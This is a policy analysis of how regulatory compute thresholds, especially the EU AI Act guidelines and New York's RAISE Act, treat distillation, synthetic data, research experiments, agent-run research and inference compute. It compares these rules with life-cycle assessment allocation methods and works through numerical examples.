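Current evidence suggests that a threshold of one-third more compute may be reasonable for further pre-training on ordinary text but is much too high for reinforcement learning. By Chinchilla's formula, a third more pre-training compute reduces the removable part of a model's loss by only about 4%. R1-Zero went from failing most of a mathematics competition to passing it after reinforcement learning that added at most a fifth more compute.

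A much lower percentage would cover many more companies. At Heim and Koessler's price, adding 4% to the training compute of the model in the example would cost about $250,000, which a small start-up could afford. Regulators could set a low percentage above which companies would only have to test the model before and after modifying it, and impose the heavier duties only if the tests showed a significant change.

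## Distillation and synthetic data

Unlike fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model's parameters, distillation trains a separate student model that may take only outputs from its teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. A law that counts only the student's own training compute could therefore treat a very capable model as a small one.

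### The three costs of a distilled model

A teacher model can pass on what it has learned to a student model in two main ways. It can write text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the student then trains on that text like any other. Or it can supply soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. If a text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the student learns from ordinary training only that "Paris" came next. A teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 90%, "located" 4% and "Lyon" almost nothing, and the student can learn much more about the language and the world from these probabilities.

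Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the compute behind a student trained on soft labels into three parts. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token a model processes, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × D_S + 6 × P_T × D_T

P_S and P_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher to produce its outputs, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six because it doesn't update the teacher's parameters.

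Suppose training a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A student model with 50 billion parameters is then trained on the teacher's output probabilities for 4.5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher takes 3.6 × 10^24. The total for the student is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5 × 10^25 if the teacher's training is included.

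Researchers include different parts of this sum for different purposes. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts the compute used to run the teacher and train the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues calculate the total with and without each of the two teacher terms, training and running. A developer planning its budget can reasonably ignore the training of a teacher that already exists, because it can't recover that compute. That reason doesn't justify leaving it out when a regulator is trying to predict what the student can do.

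### How the EU came to exempt the teacher's training

In April 2025 the European Commission published draft guidelines in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). The draft counted compute for activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It also counted the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer built into a new model, but its section on what to count did not mention distillation. Casper and colleagues took the draft to include teacher models. Their reading was plausible because a teacher's outputs feed directly into the student's training, but the draft could also have covered only the compute used to produce those outputs.

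The final guidelines settled the matter in July. Paragraph 122 lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that providers need not include. The student in the example therefore comes to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's main threshold, if the teacher's outputs are private.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the final text the other way, telling companies in its summary that if they distill a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, they must take the original model's compute into account. Paragraph 122 contradicts this, and the European Commission's own FAQ page on the guidelines doesn't discuss distillation. The guidelines are therefore the best evidence of the Commission's position, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

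Part of the confusion may come from paragraph 121, under which providers do count the compute behind existing parameters they reuse. A developer could make a student by removing some of the teacher's layers and training what remains on the teacher's outputs. Because this student starts from the teacher's parameters, the teacher's full 3 × 10^25 FLOP would count. If a second student started from random parameters and learned from the same outputs, none of it would count, even if the two students ended up equally capable.

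The Commission gives no reason for the exemption, but its outside experts had recommended something similar. If the teacher stays fixed while the student learns, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. They argue that it is extremely hard to tell how much the teacher's training improved the student's data, and that even if someone measured the improvement, they could not reliably convert it into FLOP. If two models train each other, so that each depends on the other's current state, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both.

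Another defence is that the law can regulate the teacher separately. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the teacher is well over the threshold. The draft guidelines quote a recital of the AI Act that says models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", even when a company uses them only internally. But the teacher's developer may be a different company from the student's, and tests of the teacher don't show what the student will do once millions of people can afford to run it.

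Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out the compute used to train the teacher model, and think accounting standards will achieve little unless they close it.

### Private data counts, public data doesn't

Paragraph 120 of the guidelines requires providers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. In the European Commission's example, a provider that trains on the best 10 of 100 samples counts all 100, because it could not have found the best 10 without generating the rest. A provider may leave out a failed data-generation experiment if it discards the results.

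Counting rejected samples can greatly increase the total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher writes solutions to hard problems, and the lab keeps one token in ten. To keep a trillion tokens, it has to generate ten trillion, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the 50-billion-parameter student on the kept tokens takes only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP under paragraph 120, but it would be 1.1 × 10^24 if rejected samples didn't count.

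Few developers have published enough to show how much compute they use to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, and considers phi-4 a fairly extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated that data, so Microsoft needed figures about another company's model to calculate the compute used. The April draft acknowledged this problem and allowed documented estimates, partly because a provider that buys a finished dataset may not know how many samples the seller rejected.

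Synthetic data is also becoming harder to define. Moonshot AI used models to generate whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tool specifications and grading rules. The compute used to generate these environments contributes to the finished model's capabilities, so it probably falls under the Commission's general rule. But paragraph 120 was clearly written for samples of text or images.

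Providers may leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a lab that collects billions of web pages and can't tell which ones a chatbot wrote. But paragraph 122 sets no conditions on who generated the data or how long it has been public. On a literal reading, the lab in the example could publish its trillion tokens and cut its total from 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP to as little as 3 × 10^23.

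Competitors could then use the dataset too. That should deter most labs, but a lab that releases its models openly anyway would lose less. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule for a developer's own open releases would also work here.

### What New York removed

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models without requiring a calculation of the teacher's share. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a "frontier model" was either trained with more than 10^26 operations or distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the Act could cover a student trained with about a fourteenth of the compute at which it covered an ordinary model.

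This approach has a big advantage over dividing up the teacher's compute, because a student inherits its teacher's legal status however many other students the teacher has. But the definition applied only to smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that its student was noticeably weaker. A developer that bought its training data might also not have known that a frontier model had generated it.

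The rule never took effect. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the definition of a frontier model closer to California's and dropped the part about distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also concludes that the final definition leaves out distilled models. So a student will be a frontier model in New York only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model.

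### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over a teacher's cost concerns DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues say it also left out the cost of the teacher, a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1.

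The objection is right in principle, but R1 may explain only a small part of the gap. The released version of R1 was built on V3's pre-trained base. If the version used to train V3 was also built on that base, adding R1's full cost would count the base twice, and only R1's additional training is missing. The two published estimates of the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, a closely related model, were 3.75% and 20% of the base model's pre-training compute. At DeepSeek's price, that is between $200,000 and $1.1 million. The research and experiments that DeepSeek said it had excluded probably cost much more.

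A developer that distils its own models at least has records of the compute used to train the teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress that month.

Counting the compute used to run the teacher would add little to the student's reported total for distillation on this scale. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and the teacher used 200 billion parameters for each token, all 16 million exchanges took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the EU's main threshold. Counting the compute used to train the teacher would add much more, but the student's developer wouldn't know the figure, and a company that had used fraudulent accounts would be unlikely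 to declare the teacher.

### How life-cycle assessment divides a shared burden

ISO 14044 ranks the ways to handle allocation problems like the cow's milk and beef. Practitioners should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by widening the study to cover all the products together. If neither works, they should divide the emissions according to a physical relationship between the products and the process. If that isn't possible either, they can divide them by economic value.

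The choice of allocation method matters even in simple cases. Suppose a mill crushes a tonne of soybeans into 800 kilograms of meal worth $320 and 200 kilograms of oil worth $200. Allocation by weight assigns the oil 20% of the emissions, and allocation by value assigns it 38%. If the price of oil doubles, its share by value rises to 56%, although the mill operates as before. Supporters of economic allocation reply that the mill runs because its products earn money, so revenue is a better guide than weight to what causes the emissions.

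Recycling is a closer parallel to distillation because the material is used again after the first product is discarded. Suppose making a kilogram of new aluminium emits 10 kilograms of CO2 and remelting a kilogram of scrap emits 0.5. A manufacturer makes drinks cans from new metal, and another company later melts them down to make window frames.

| Method | Cans | Window frames |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 10 kg | 0.5 kg |
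| Avoided burden | 0.5 kg | 10 kg |

The cut-off method assigns all the emissions from making the metal to the cans, and only those from remelting it to the frames. Under the avoided-burden method, the can manufacturer counts emissions from both making the metal and remelting it, but gets a 10-kilogram credit because the scrap replaces new metal. The frame manufacturer reports the scrap as if it were new. Both methods total 10.5 kilograms, but the cut-off method rewards companies for using scrap, while the avoided-burden method rewards them for making recyclable products.

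Metal producers tend to prefer the avoided-burden method. They point out that demand for scrap already exceeds supply, so a company that insists on recycled aluminium mostly takes it from another buyer. Critics object to giving a building credit today for recycling that may happen in fifty years, if at all. The EU's method for product footprints compromises by splitting the burdens and credits between the two users, in proportions that depend on the material.

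The Commission's distillation rule is a cut-off. The student's total includes the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train it. Similarly, the window frame's total includes the emissions from remelting the metal, but not those from originally producing it. ISO's first preference is to widen the study, which here would mean assessing the teacher and all its students together. Casper and colleagues briefly suggest something similar, saying that lawmakers may want to regulate families of models.

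Neither physical nor economic shares fit distillation well. A lab could split the teacher's training compute among its uses in proportion to the tokens generated for each. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and generates 99 trillion tokens for paying customers and one trillion for a student, the student's share is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Splitting the compute by revenue would give a small share to a student that the lab gives away. But how much the student learned doesn't depend on how much customers use the teacher or on the student's price.

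### One teacher, several students

For recycled materials, ISO 14044 also allows practitioners to divide emissions by the number of later uses. The equivalent for distillation would be to divide the teacher's training compute equally among its students. The table applies this and two other rules to the teacher that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with students that each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs.

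| Rule | Each student's total, with five students | Each student's total, with ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off: none of the teacher's training | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Full burden: all of it | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Equal shares | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |

With equal shares, all five students exceed the EU's threshold, but adding a sixth would bring each student's share down to exactly 10^25, and the presumption applies only above that figure. The first five students would be just as capable as before. The sixth wouldn't need to be useful, because even a tiny student trained in an afternoon would be assigned an equal share of the teacher's compute.

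Shared allocation therefore rewards a lab for making more students, just as dividing research compute among models rewards it for releasing more models. A regulator could weight the shares by student size, which would stop labs from adding tiny students to shrink the other shares. But a real family of ten models would still look weaker than if two labs had released the same models, each using its own teacher.

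Full burden removes this incentive but covers too much. A student model with a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, might take 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. Including the teacher's training would bring its total to just over 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that the student posed systemic risk. If the teacher had learned from an older teacher, the developer would presumably have to add that model's training too, and so on.

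A better approach would follow the avoided-burden method, in which the window-frame manufacturer reports the emissions from making the new metal it would otherwise have needed. A student's developer could report the compute it would have needed to train an equally capable model without a teacher. The teacher's developer should get no credit in return, since teaching a student doesn't make the teacher less capable.

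### Measuring how much a student gains

To choose among these rules, regulators need to know how closely a student's ability follows its teacher's compute. The best evidence so far comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In some experiments, they kept the student the same and varied the teacher's size and training data. The student's loss depended on the teacher only through the teacher's own loss. A large teacher trained briefly and a smaller one trained for longer produced equally good students if they predicted text equally well.

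Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. This effect counts against the full-burden rule, which would add more compute to the student's total for a stronger teacher even where that teacher had left the student less capable.

Their compute comparisons suggest that the right figure usually lies between the cut-off and the full burden. When they counted all three uses of compute, ordinary training with the same total always produced a better model of the student's size, so a full-burden total makes a student look more capable than it is. When the teacher already existed and its training didn't count, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. Below that level, a cut-off total makes a student look less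 capable than it is.

These models were far smaller than models near legal thresholds, and they learned from soft labels on ordinary web text. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well the students predicted text, so the results may not hold for a student that learns to reason from a teacher's worked solutions.

A student model can also gain some of a teacher's ability without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a method that compares the two models' attempts at a set of tasks and puts the lessons in a document, which the student uses as it works. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the student, the method closed 83% of the gap with the teacher on spreadsheet tasks and 95% on simulated household tasks. Producing the spreadsheet document cost $3.28. The tasks were narrow, but the improvement wouldn't show up under any rule for counting training compute, because the student's parameters didn't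 change.

Researchers could run a more direct experiment on students that do train on a teacher's outputs. They would train copies of one student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, using teachers trained with 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. They would then test each copy, including on dangerous skills, and find how much compute a model trained without a teacher would need to match it.

If the three students matched models trained with 8 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the teacher's compute would hardly matter, and regulators could use the cut-off and multiply the student's total by about 1.8. If the students instead matched models trained with 10^25, 2.4 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, something close to full burden would be justified. Either way, the adjustment would depend on what the student gained, so a lab couldn't lower it by making more students.

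## Failed runs, experiments and research done by AI agents

Much of a large lab's research compute goes to things it never releases, such as small trial runs, rejected designs, runs that crash, and synthetic data that turns out to be useless. If a rule counted all of it, the totals for many models would be several times larger than the compute of their final training runs.

### The final run's share

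*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went to the final runs of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
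| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Neither disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated each model's FLOP and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If the assumed chips achieve 25% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The cost rises to $5.6 million at 15% of peak speed and $3 an hour, and falls to $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50. The error bars are wide because the inputs were drawn from ranges like these in 50,000 repetitions of the calculation.

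A single model can also change the result. Hailuo 02, a video generator, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%. That figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever the company spent on video research.

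Three companies are a small sample, but direct measurements at the Allen Institute for AI support the same conclusion. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) tracked the electricity used to create the institute's OLMo models. The 813 development runs emitted 159 tonnes of CO2 and the final runs emitted 312 tonnes, so development caused about a third of the combined emissions.

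*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that development took 82% of the chip-hours for the newer Olmo 3 models, even without counting the time spent generating synthetic data on a separate supercomputer.

| Stage of training | Total chip-hours | Development's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
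| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

Each added training stage has its own settings and data to test, and outside pre-training the final runs are small compared with the tests. Development's share of total emissions rose from 34% to 81%. The Olmo 3 study reports a smaller increase because it gives the earlier share as about 50%, which is development's emissions divided by those of the final runs, not by the total.

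*Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, an Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, repeats the 50% figure and cites two other cases. The final run caused 37% of the project's emissions for BLOOM, an open language model, but only 4% for Moshi, a speech model that a new lab built from scratch. The paper estimates that a whole project emits two to three times as much as its final run for a familiar design and up to 25 times as much for a novel one.

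### What a wider count does to the threshold

Suppose a lab's final run takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's main threshold. If final runs make up 10% to 23% of the lab's R&D compute, the whole project takes between 3.5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of that compute counted, a lab with the same proportions would cross the threshold with a final run of 1 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting everything without raising the threshold would in effect lower it four- to tenfold for models whose developers now count only the final run. The effect would be smaller for developers that already count private synthetic data, as the EU requires.

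These are upper estimates, because the shares measure dollars, not FLOP, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs, when labs work hard to keep them busy. If a dollar spent on research yields half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on final runs, a lab that spends 10% of its budget on final runs uses 18% of its FLOP on them, and one that spends 23% uses 37%. The project's total is then between 2.1 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Measuring in FLOP should shrink the gap between development and final runs, because lower utilisation means fewer operations per chip-hour, although the Olmo 3 study suggests the gap would grow.

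Lawmakers could raise the threshold to compensate, but no single multiplier would suit every lab. Suppose the EU counted everything and raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If Denain and Wu's shares held for FLOP, a lab like OpenAI would cross the threshold with a final run of 4.8 × 10^24, while a lab like MiniMax would need one of 1.1 × 10^25. If each lab did a final run of 8 × 10^24, the first lab's model would be over the threshold and the second's would be under it.

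### An estimate that was 88 times too high

Outsiders have tried to estimate research compute before, with a famous mistake. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. They reported that the search ran for 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as it would for a full-size Transformer on eight chips, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

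979,000,000 / 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,000 hours

They multiplied this by the machine's power use, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the total to emissions using the average for American electricity. The result was 284 tonnes of CO2, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) used Google's own data to put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. The program had tested designs on small stand-in tasks, and the researchers had scaled up only what it found. Mistaking the small tasks for full-size ones made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's more efficient equipment accounts for a further factor of about 4.7, so the emissions estimate was 88 times too high overall.

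Newspapers then added a boundary error by reporting the search's emissions as those of training one model. This was an easy mistake to make, because the original paper's table listed the search under the heading "Training one model". But the line above gave the emissions from training a large Transformer once, which were about 3,300 times smaller. Patterson and colleagues compare the search to a supercomputer simulation used to design an LED bulb. It would be wrong to add all of the simulation's emissions to the footprint of each bulb.

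Strubell and colleagues' figures were more reliable when they had logs. For one of their own language models, they found 4,789 training jobs over about six months. These took 240,000 chip-hours, compared with 120 for training the model once. The model was small enough for researchers to train it thousands of times, which nobody could do with a run that takes a month. A multiplier taken from one kind of project can therefore be badly wrong for another. A regulator that wants to know a lab's research compute should require the lab to log it as the work happens.

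### Scrap and research

Life-cycle assessments usually attribute the emissions from a factory's scrap to the units it sells. If a foundry emits 100 kilograms of CO2 for each part it casts and rejects 20 of every 100, each good part's footprint is 125 kilograms, because the foundry emits 10,000 kilograms to make 80 good parts. Assessments commonly leave out emissions from the research that went into designing the part.

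Leaving out research makes little difference when a factory sells millions of light bulbs, but an AI lab may release only a few models a year. Bashir and colleagues say that ISO 14044 lets practitioners exclude only processes too small to matter, typically those below 1% of energy or mass. They argue that research using 50% to 96% of a project's energy can't be excluded on those grounds. They want shared rules for AI like those that specify what environmental declarations for other products must cover.

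The European Commission treats compute much as these assessments treat emissions. It counts discarded samples of private synthetic data, as a foundry would count rejected castings. But providers may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The examples in the guidelines are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the provider discards.

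The boundary between scrap and research can be abrupt. Suppose a lab uses 10^24 FLOP to generate a dataset. All of that compute counts if the lab trains on the best 1% of the samples, but none of it counts if the lab judges the whole dataset bad and discards it. A lab just above the threshold could therefore lower its total by 10^24 FLOP by giving up a small amount of useful data.

Failed training runs are harder to classify, and the guidelines don't list them separately. If a run crashes and the lab resumes from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy still contributed to the released model. If the lab abandons a run because its settings were wrong, the engineers may have learned something from it, but it contributed nothing else.

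A lab might also train five versions of a model that differ only in their random starting parameters and release the best. The Commission counts rejected synthetic samples, and by the same reasoning all five runs should count. The lab didn't learn a better method from the four rejected models, but they gave it more to choose from.

### When an agent learns the lesson

The human-lessons exemption dates from July 2025, and AI agents have since taken over a lot of research work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

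OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up, examines how much coding agents speed up research and where their performance is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

Suppose an agent trains 200 small models overnight on different mixtures of data, finds the best mixture and enters it in the settings for the final run. On a literal reading, no human learnt anything, so the exemption doesn't apply. The 200 runs contributed to the model's capabilities, so they count under the Commission's general rule. If an engineer instead looks at the results in the morning and types in the same mixture, the runs are exempt, even though the final model is identical. Even the search for the Evolved Transformer would have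 been difficult to classify, because a program chose which designs to keep.

The exemption covers compute that helps *only* through what people learn from it. A lab could try to keep the exemption by having an employee approve every result, and it would have a reasonable case. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. But if both an engineer and an agent use what an experiment showed, the lab and the regulator could still reasonably disagree about whether the experiment's compute qualifies.

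The word "humans" also roughly limited how much compute the exemption could cover, because researchers have time to plan and interpret only so many experiments. Agents loosen that limit. OpenAI recorded 24.8 hours of agent work, or 3.1 workdays, for each human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Research did not necessarily go 3.1 times faster, since several agents can work at once and some of their work may be useless. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although The Rundown AI notes that the company had more compute available too.

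Agents use compute themselves, in addition to the compute used by the experiments they run. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Suppose the average researcher at a lab spends a tenth of that, and a dollar buys 100,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. That researcher's agents would use about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. For 200 researchers working 250 days, the total would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a quarter of the EU's threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to treat this compute, some of which helps design the next model while the rest goes to routine office work.

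The simplest fix would be to delete "by humans" from the exemption. Providers could then leave out compute that affects a model only by changing how they train it, whether a human or an AI agent worked out the change. They would still count compute that produced the model's parameters or its private training data. If a lab trained its next model on transcripts of its agents' research, the compute used to write those transcripts would count as synthetic data generation, even if the research had failed.

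This would treat the overnight runs the same whether an engineer or an agent read the results. But it would exempt more and more compute as agents do more of the research, so labs should still have to disclose that compute. The alternative is to count all experiments, which makes sense only if they help to predict what a model can do.

### Do experiments predict capability?

The compute used to develop an idea can be a poor guide to the idea's value. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations in the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took negligible compute. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the compute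 in a final training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments that never reached a published paper, and often later tests of whether an idea still helps at a larger scale. They also exclude post-training, where the Olmo 3 developers used over 90% of their compute for development. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount needed was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Breakthroughs that need little compute may therefore be less typical of current research than of the period he studied.

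The Evolved Transformer is a useful case because both the compute used to find it and the savings from using it are known. The search took 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Google then used the design for Meena, a chatbot that took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Training Meena emitted 96 tonnes, and the design avoided another 48.5 tonnes, so training without it would have taken roughly 50% more compute. Including the search in Meena's compute total would add less than 3%, which greatly understates what the search contributed. A later search found a better design, Primer, which matched the original Transformer's quality 4.2 times faster, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022).

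Counting research compute can also overstate what a model gained from it. Once a lab discovers what works, a competitor can learn it from a publication, a rumour or the model's behaviour, and skip most of the experiments. If both labs then train equally capable models, counting all research compute gives the first lab a much larger total. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their data. MiniMax and Z.ai were both behind the leading labs. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

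With better data, researchers could test whether experiments add anything to a prediction based on the final run:

S = a + b × log₁₀ F + c × log₁₀ E

Here S is a model's capability score, F is the FLOP in its final run, E is the FLOP its developer used on experiments beforehand, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. If b were 10 points and c were 1 point, using ten times as much compute on experiments would predict the same improvement as a final run about 26% larger. If c were close to zero, E would measure little besides the developer's effort. But final runs and experiments have both grown over time, and labs copy one another, so the fitted numbers could easily be misleading.

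For a cleaner test, a lab could keep its own January training recipe, use it to train several small models in December, and compare them with models trained using the December recipe. It could then calculate how much more compute the January recipe needs to reach the same capability. Barnett suggests estimating this kind of compute-equivalent gain for individual innovations. If the January recipe needed three times as much compute, a final run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP with the December recipe would be equivalent to one of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with the January recipe, whether the year's experiments took 10^24 FLOP or 10^26.

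To judge the failed runs separately, the lab would also have to record how much compute each experiment used, what it tested, and whether the result changed the recipe. A failure can be valuable if it stops the lab from trying a bad idea in a much larger run. If several labs kept such records, researchers could check whether recipes improve with the total number of experiments or only with the number that succeed. In the second case, a regulator would have little reason to count the failures.

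## Compute spent after release

Failed runs and experiments usually end before a model is released, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Inference compute can also make a model more capable without changing its parameters, so a lab that stays below a training threshold may be able to make up the missing capability after release. Counting inference as well is an imperfect remedy, because inference covers several activities and the amount of compute they use is often a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

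### How a finished model gets better answers

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two operations per parameter. If it answers a hard problem in ten tokens, it can do very little calculation to solve it. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning first lets it do about a thousand times as much and build each step on the ones before.

Developers can also let a model try many times. As in the earlier hacking example, ten attempts can raise a 10% success rate to 65% if a program can recognise success. More attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do at all. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half. It completes 5% of the tasks with one attempt each and almost 50% with fifty, but no number of attempts would get it past 50%.

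Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives an example from Go. AlphaGo Zero's finished network, without searching ahead, had an estimated Elo rating (a score based on game results) of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185. A player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000. Ord expects language models to gain most from extra inference on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

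### The exchange rate between training and inference

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute per request. Using 100 to 1,000 times more per request than a baseline usually allowed a model to reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. Most abilities stopped improving beyond that point, but mathematics and programming continued to improve. In those two areas, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

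One proposal would count inference compute above a baseline towards the threshold. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 1,000 times the baseline inference compute, which the proposal treats as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. This brings the model's total to 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. However, the inference figures in the example, 10^11 and 10^15 FLOP, differ by a factor of 10,000, not 1,000.

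The rule's baseline is a bigger problem. It treats 10^11 FLOP as the normal compute for one request to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If that model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla study recommended, it has roughly 90 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP on a single token. An ordinary 500-token answer takes 9 × 10^13 FLOP, about 900 times the baseline, before the model does any extra reasoning. Read literally, the rule would multiply the training compute of almost any chatbot by nearly 100. A workable version would need to compare long answers with ordinary ones.

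Ord uses a similar conversion, in which multiplying inference compute by k improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by k^0.7. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The two estimates only weakly confirm each other, because both draw on the same 2023 Epoch AI study, published before labs released reasoning models.

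Later evidence suggests that inference can do more than the older studies found, but it doesn't reliably show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. Ord reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without performance reaching a plateau. The two models differ, so some of the improvement came from training. In September 2026, Ansari wrote that these inference methods sometimes use about as much compute as a small training run.

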